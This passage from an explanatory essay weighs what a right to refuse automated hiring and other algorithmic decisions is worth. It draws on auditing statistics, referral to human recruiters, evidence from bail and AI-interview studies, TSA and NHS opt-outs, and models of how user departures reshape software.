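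Cen and Raghavan also point out that people can consider facts nobody planned for, while most data-driven systems accept only a fixed set of inputs. The farmer can tell a recruiter that she ran a packing shed every harvest. This difference is smaller than it was in 2022, because an employer can now have a language model read her explanation, though the model may not give it proper weight.

The comparison with recruiters defeats one argument for refusal, that software is arbitrary and people are not. It doesn't address the complaint about repetition, and it doesn't excuse an employer for leaving faults in its software that it could find and fix.

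### What better tests and referral can repair

Testing subgroups would help the 40 if the auditor thought to look for them. An auditor who checked all 40 would see the problem, because a system with a 20 per cent error rate would be expected to reject about eight of them. But audits often use samples, and a sample of 200 able applicants would include only about four with unusual histories. There is a less than 3 per cent chance that bad luck alone would lead to three or more rejections among those four, so that result would look like strong evidence of a problem. But if the auditor also checked 49 other groups of four, bad luck would probably produce at least one result like that.

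*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes tests that adjust to the size of the group and calculate the smallest difference they could detect. An auditor could then report that a group had too few people to judge, which is more honest than passing the system for that group. But no test can cover every possible group, and some applicants will be unusual in ways that no one else is.

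Estimates of uncertainty can help people who belong to no obvious group. Cooper and colleagues built a system that combines many models and gives no answer unless enough of them agree, which at the setting they used meant roughly 86 per cent. In a test on census data, individual models misclassified 17 per cent of people on average. The combined system misclassified 8 per cent of the people it answered for. The error rate for the people it set aside was close to 40 per cent. An employer that referred such cases to recruiters would be using the recruiters' time where the software is least reliable.

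Referral can create a lot of work. On the defendants' records, the same method would have set aside almost half of all cases, and if the warehouse's data were as unclear, recruiters would have to read nearly 5,000 applications. Cooper and colleagues have a version that sets aside fewer people but makes more mistakes about the rest. The system may also refer some groups more often than others, which helps those groups only if the recruiters judge their applications well.

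Referral would probably help many of the 150 who lost out because of the choice of model, since equally good models disagree about them. It might do little for the 32, because if the training data contained hardly anyone like them, every model could reject them with confidence. As Cooper and colleagues note, models can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The employer could also refer anyone whose history looks unlike those in the training data, but this would work only if the application form captures what is unusual about the applicant.

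The applicant may know that she is unusual even if the software does not detect it. If all 40 asked for a recruiter, 18 more of them would get through. If 40 ordinary able applicants did the same, about six fewer would get through, because recruiters would reject 14 of them and the software would have wrongly rejected only seven or eight. So a human route helps most when the people who take it can tell that the software is likely to assess them wrongly. The farmer can probably tell, but the 150 have no way of knowing.

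## What a right to refuse is worth in practice

Asking for a recruiter helps the farmer only if recruiters judge people like her better than the software does and asking doesn't count against her. If refusing rarely helps the person who refuses, applicants lose little when California's exception takes away the opt-out. But refusals also affect other people, because they change the data from which software learns and can help a regulator find where something has gone wrong.

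### Whether a human decides better

The best-known comparison comes from bail hearings, where American judges predict how a defendant will behave if released before trial. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on several years of New York City cases. Nobody knows how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so they compared strict judges with lenient ones who handled similar cases. In their simulation, the algorithm could have cut misconduct, such as missing a court date, by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed about 42 per cent fewer people with no more misconduct. The judges did worse partly because they gave weight to things that didn't predict anything.

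Judges who see an algorithm's advice don't necessarily improve on it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A defendant who insists on human discretion can't choose to have his case heard by one of the other 10 per cent.

More recent evidence comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) describe an experiment with about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and some to an AI voice agent, and let the rest choose. In the AI group, 9.73 per cent of applicants received job offers, compared with 8.70 per cent in the human group, although the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 17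 per cent more likely to be in the job a month later, and reported gender discrimination about half as often. The 2026 version of the paper reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

However, human recruiters made every hiring decision in this experiment, after reviewing the interview and a separate test. The results show that AI can collect information well, but not that software should decide. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, also points out that the results come from a single recruitment company and mostly entry-level jobs. About 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Offering those applicants a recruiter would probably have increased the gains.

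On this evidence, someone who insists on a human decision may well be choosing the less accurate method, unless her case is unusual, like the farmer's.

### What refusing costs the person

At hundreds of American airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses software to compare travellers' faces with their identity documents. Travellers may decline, but 74 per cent of those surveyed by the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, didn't know this, according to Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025). The group collected 420 reports from travellers at 91 airports. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology*, 67 per cent of those who declined the scan said they had experienced verbal abuse, public shaming or extra scrutiny.

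The Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply to Fly?* explains that the group asked people to send in their experiences while campaigning on the issue, so these figures probably overstate the problem. But a federal oversight board also criticised the TSA's notices. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* says the board's report mentions that an officer wrongly told US Senator Jeff Merkley that declining would cause delays.

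Even an employer that treats refusals politely may draw conclusions from them. When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose their interviewer, the 78 per cent who chose the AI had lower test scores than those who chose a human. An employer that noticed this could treat a request for a human as a good sign.

Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens when job applicants can choose their interviewer, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the results. In the model, if employers ignore which interviewer an applicant chose, applicants gain from having the choice and employers lose. If employers take it into account, stronger applicants gain, while weaker ones end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. Unlike most extra options, this one can hurt applicants who ignore it, because employers can infer something about them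 from that decision.

At the warehouse, a recruiter might instead suspect that anyone who avoids the software has something to hide. California law forbids employers to retaliate against applicants for using their privacy rights, but an applicant would find it hard to prove that a recruiter had marked her down for opting out. It would be safer to mix the applications of people who opted out with others that need a human decision, without telling the recruiter which are which.

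### How many people refuse

England's health service runs a large, well-documented opt-out. Since 2018, patients have been able to stop the NHS from using their confidential information for research and planning. The comparison with hiring is loose, because these patients are refusing a use of their data rather than an automated decision. But refusing burdens them very little, since their own care stays the same and they can opt out in an app.

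By 31 May 2026, 5.62 per cent of patients had opted out, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. In its survey of 1,279 UK adults that month, 27 per cent thought they had opted out, and 36 per cent didn't know they could.

More people might refuse if someone asked them. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), from the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, reports that nearly half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules. The doctors' practices with the highest rates of a related opt-out appear to be those that ask new patients about it directly. People don't always do what they tell a survey they would, but a low refusal rate is weak evidence that everyone else is content.

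In hiring, people who object may not apply. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would do the matching than among those told that humans would do it or told nothing about the method. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, a 2026 survey experiment with 1,919 people, those who doubted an employer's right to use AI for hiring decisions were more willing to withdraw. An employer that offers no opt-out may lose such applicants without ever learning why.

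### How departures change the software

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when people abandon a service that works badly for them. For example, a company might regularly retrain its speech recogniser on recordings from current users. People with an uncommon accent get worse results, so more of them stop using it. The next version is then trained on fewer of their recordings and may work even worse for those who remain.

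Their model tracks the size of each group from one round of training to the next:

next round's users = current users × share who stay + new users

Suppose 1,000 new people from each of two groups join every round, and the share of each group that leaves equals the software's error rate for that group. A group with a 10 per cent error rate settles at 10,000 users, since 1,000 leave and 1,000 arrive each round. A group with a 40 per cent error rate settles at 2,500. The group with the higher error rate supplies half of the new users but only a fifth of the data, and retraining on that data will tend to raise its error rate further.

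Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this can happen even if both groups start with equal numbers and equal accuracy. In one simulation, chance differences led the model to favour one group, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the other was left. They also paid participants to copy tweets with the help of autocomplete software and asked whether they would keep using it. When they trained the software to limit its worst errors instead of its average error, the share of people copying tweets in African-American English who would keep using it rose from 70 to 85 per cent. They simulated the long-term effects because a full experiment would have cost too much, and they warn that their method is unsuitable for loans or admissions.

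A fairness rule can also backfire if it doesn't address people's reasons for leaving, according to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019). For example, if people leave because of errors, equalising error rates keeps the groups in proportion, but equalising something else may not.

Opt-outs can add to what an employer knows about unusual applicants if those applicants go to recruiters instead of withdrawing. The software can't learn to assess them if they all opt out, but it learns little about the people it rejects anyway, because the employer never sees them at work. Of the 40 able applicants with unusual histories, the software would accept only eight, while recruiters would accept 26. If the employer recorded how those 26 performed, it would have evidence about people whom the software tends to turn away.

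### Choosing what to disclose

A person may also want to withhold certain facts from a model without refusing it altogether. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) presents "participatory systems", which let people do this and tell them how much accuracy they would gain by disclosing each fact. The system should ask someone for a fact only if it improves the expected accuracy of predictions for people like them. Someone who discloses nothing should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a generic model that uses no personal facts.

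In one invented example, a generic model misclassifies 50 of 101 people. A model that also uses age and sex misclassifies 24, but all 24 are older women, whom the generic model classifies correctly. If the older women can withhold their age and sex and get the generic model's prediction, the system misclassifies nobody.

Joren and colleagues then tested the idea on six sets of medical data. In five of the six, ordinary models that used personal facts made predictions worse for at least one group. The more flexible participatory systems had the lowest overall error rates in all six. One of them cut the error rate in predicting deaths in intensive care from 20.4 to 11.1 per cent while asking for only three-quarters of the personal facts.

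Most of the gain in accuracy came from using several models suited to different groups. For sleep apnoea, a simple opt-out reduced the error rate only from 29.1 to 28.9 per cent, while the extra models brought it down to 24.1 per cent. But the simple opt-out protected individuals, because the researchers no longer detected any group that was worse off from having its personal facts used.

No real patients made these choices. The researchers assumed that people would disclose a fact whenever doing so improved the predictions about them. They also assumed that people want accurate predictions, but an unsuitable job applicant would rather be accepted by mistake. They warned that opt-outs could bias the data used for later retraining. Still, an employer could borrow the idea of telling people what they stand to gain. If the farmer knew that recruiters were much less likely than the software to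 reject able people with unusual histories, she could make a sensible choice.

### What refusals tell an overseer

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps some people from leaving at once, which gives their complaints time to work. Managers can learn from departures that something is wrong, but not what it is.

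Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken complaint. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they had to compete with lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the state covered the railways' losses, so managers faced neither angry customers nor bankruptcy.

Opting out had more effect on the NHS in 2021, when it planned to collect patient records from family doctors for research and planning. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that about 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June. The NHS delayed the scheme and later put it on hold.

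Opt-outs can be a misleading signal too. In August 2026, James Frith, a British health minister, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that about 60,000 people had opted out over four months. He was concerned that mistrust of Palantir, the American company behind an NHS data platform, was making patients less willing to share their data, according to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*.

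But the national opt-out doesn't apply to the platform, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). Anyone who opted out to avoid Palantir therefore withdrew their data from research but not from the platform. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 44,000 people have also filed formal objections to the platform. These complaints identify the problem much more precisely than opt-outs do.

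Refusals could give an auditor of hiring software similar leads. If 5 per cent of applicants usually asked for a recruiter, and 20 per cent did so after an update, the auditor would have a good reason to examine the update. The work records of people hired through recruiters would help as well. If former farmers turned out to be good packers, the auditor could check how the software scored farmers who hadn't opted out. (Scoring the ones who had would defeat the purpose of their refusal.)

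An employer that relies on California's exception gives a regulator neither source of evidence, so the regulator depends more on complaints from rejected applicants.

Hirschman's worry about easy exit applies here too. Once the farmer gets a job through a recruiter, she has little reason to complain about the software. Some applicants who stay with the software can't tell that it has misjudged them, so perhaps nobody will press the employer to fix it. The employer could ask people why they are opting out, as long as they don't have to answer.

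### When refusals burden other people

The employer has to pay recruiters to read the applications of people who opt out. If each application takes ten minutes and 6 per cent of the company's 10,000 applicants opt out, recruiters need 100 hours. If 22 per cent opt out, which is the share who chose a human interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, they need about 370 hours. A large employer could probably afford either.

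Same-day hiring is harder. If a firm receives 3,000 résumés and 6 per cent of applicants opt out, five recruiters would need six hours to read those 180 applications. If they had only three hours, the firm could still promise that a recruiter would read up to 90 applications, chosen by lottery if more people asked. The CPPA's preferred example therefore supports capping opt-outs better than it supports removing the right to opt out, especially for employers that can take longer to hire.

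Refusals can also make data less useful to everyone else. medConfidential argues that warnings of refusals irreparably damaging medical research have always been hypothetical, though as a privacy campaigner it has an interest in that conclusion. A few missing patients would matter more in research on a rare disease. England's national opt-out from data sharing doesn't remove patients from its register of cancers and rare diseases, but they can opt out of the register separately, according to the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out*.

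Fraud is a stronger reason for a limit, because dishonest people have the most to gain by avoiding a system that would catch them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that all 100 dishonest claimants opt out, along with 5 per cent of the honest ones, or 495 people. Fraud then makes up 17 per cent of the claims that officials handle, compared with 1 per cent of all claims. Taxpayers lose money if officials miss frauds that the software would have caught, and the 495 honest people suffer if officials become suspicious of everyone who opted out.

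This can justify making a fraud check compulsory, but only if the software catches frauds that officials miss. Michigan's MiDAS system, whose fraud findings were mostly false, would not have qualified. Even with a good check, the agency doesn't have to automate the whole decision. It could run every claim through the software, then have an official decide the flagged claims and those of people who had opted out of automated eligibility decisions.

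A traveller can refuse the TSA's face scan at an airport, but she still has to prove her identity another way. Letting her refuse may reduce security slightly, because officers may be worse than the software at matching faces. According to The Washington Times (2025), the TSA's one-to-one face matching wrongly lets through fewer than one person in 100,000. When David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in 2014, the officers accepted about 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone else. The two tests were very different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if impostors began to use the opt-out, the TSA would have a good reason to restrict it.

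The warehouse applicant isn't avoiding a fraud check, so her request mainly takes up the recruiter's time. An employer that wants to refuse it should therefore have to show that it can't spare that time for the vacancy, and evidence that its software works doesn't show this.
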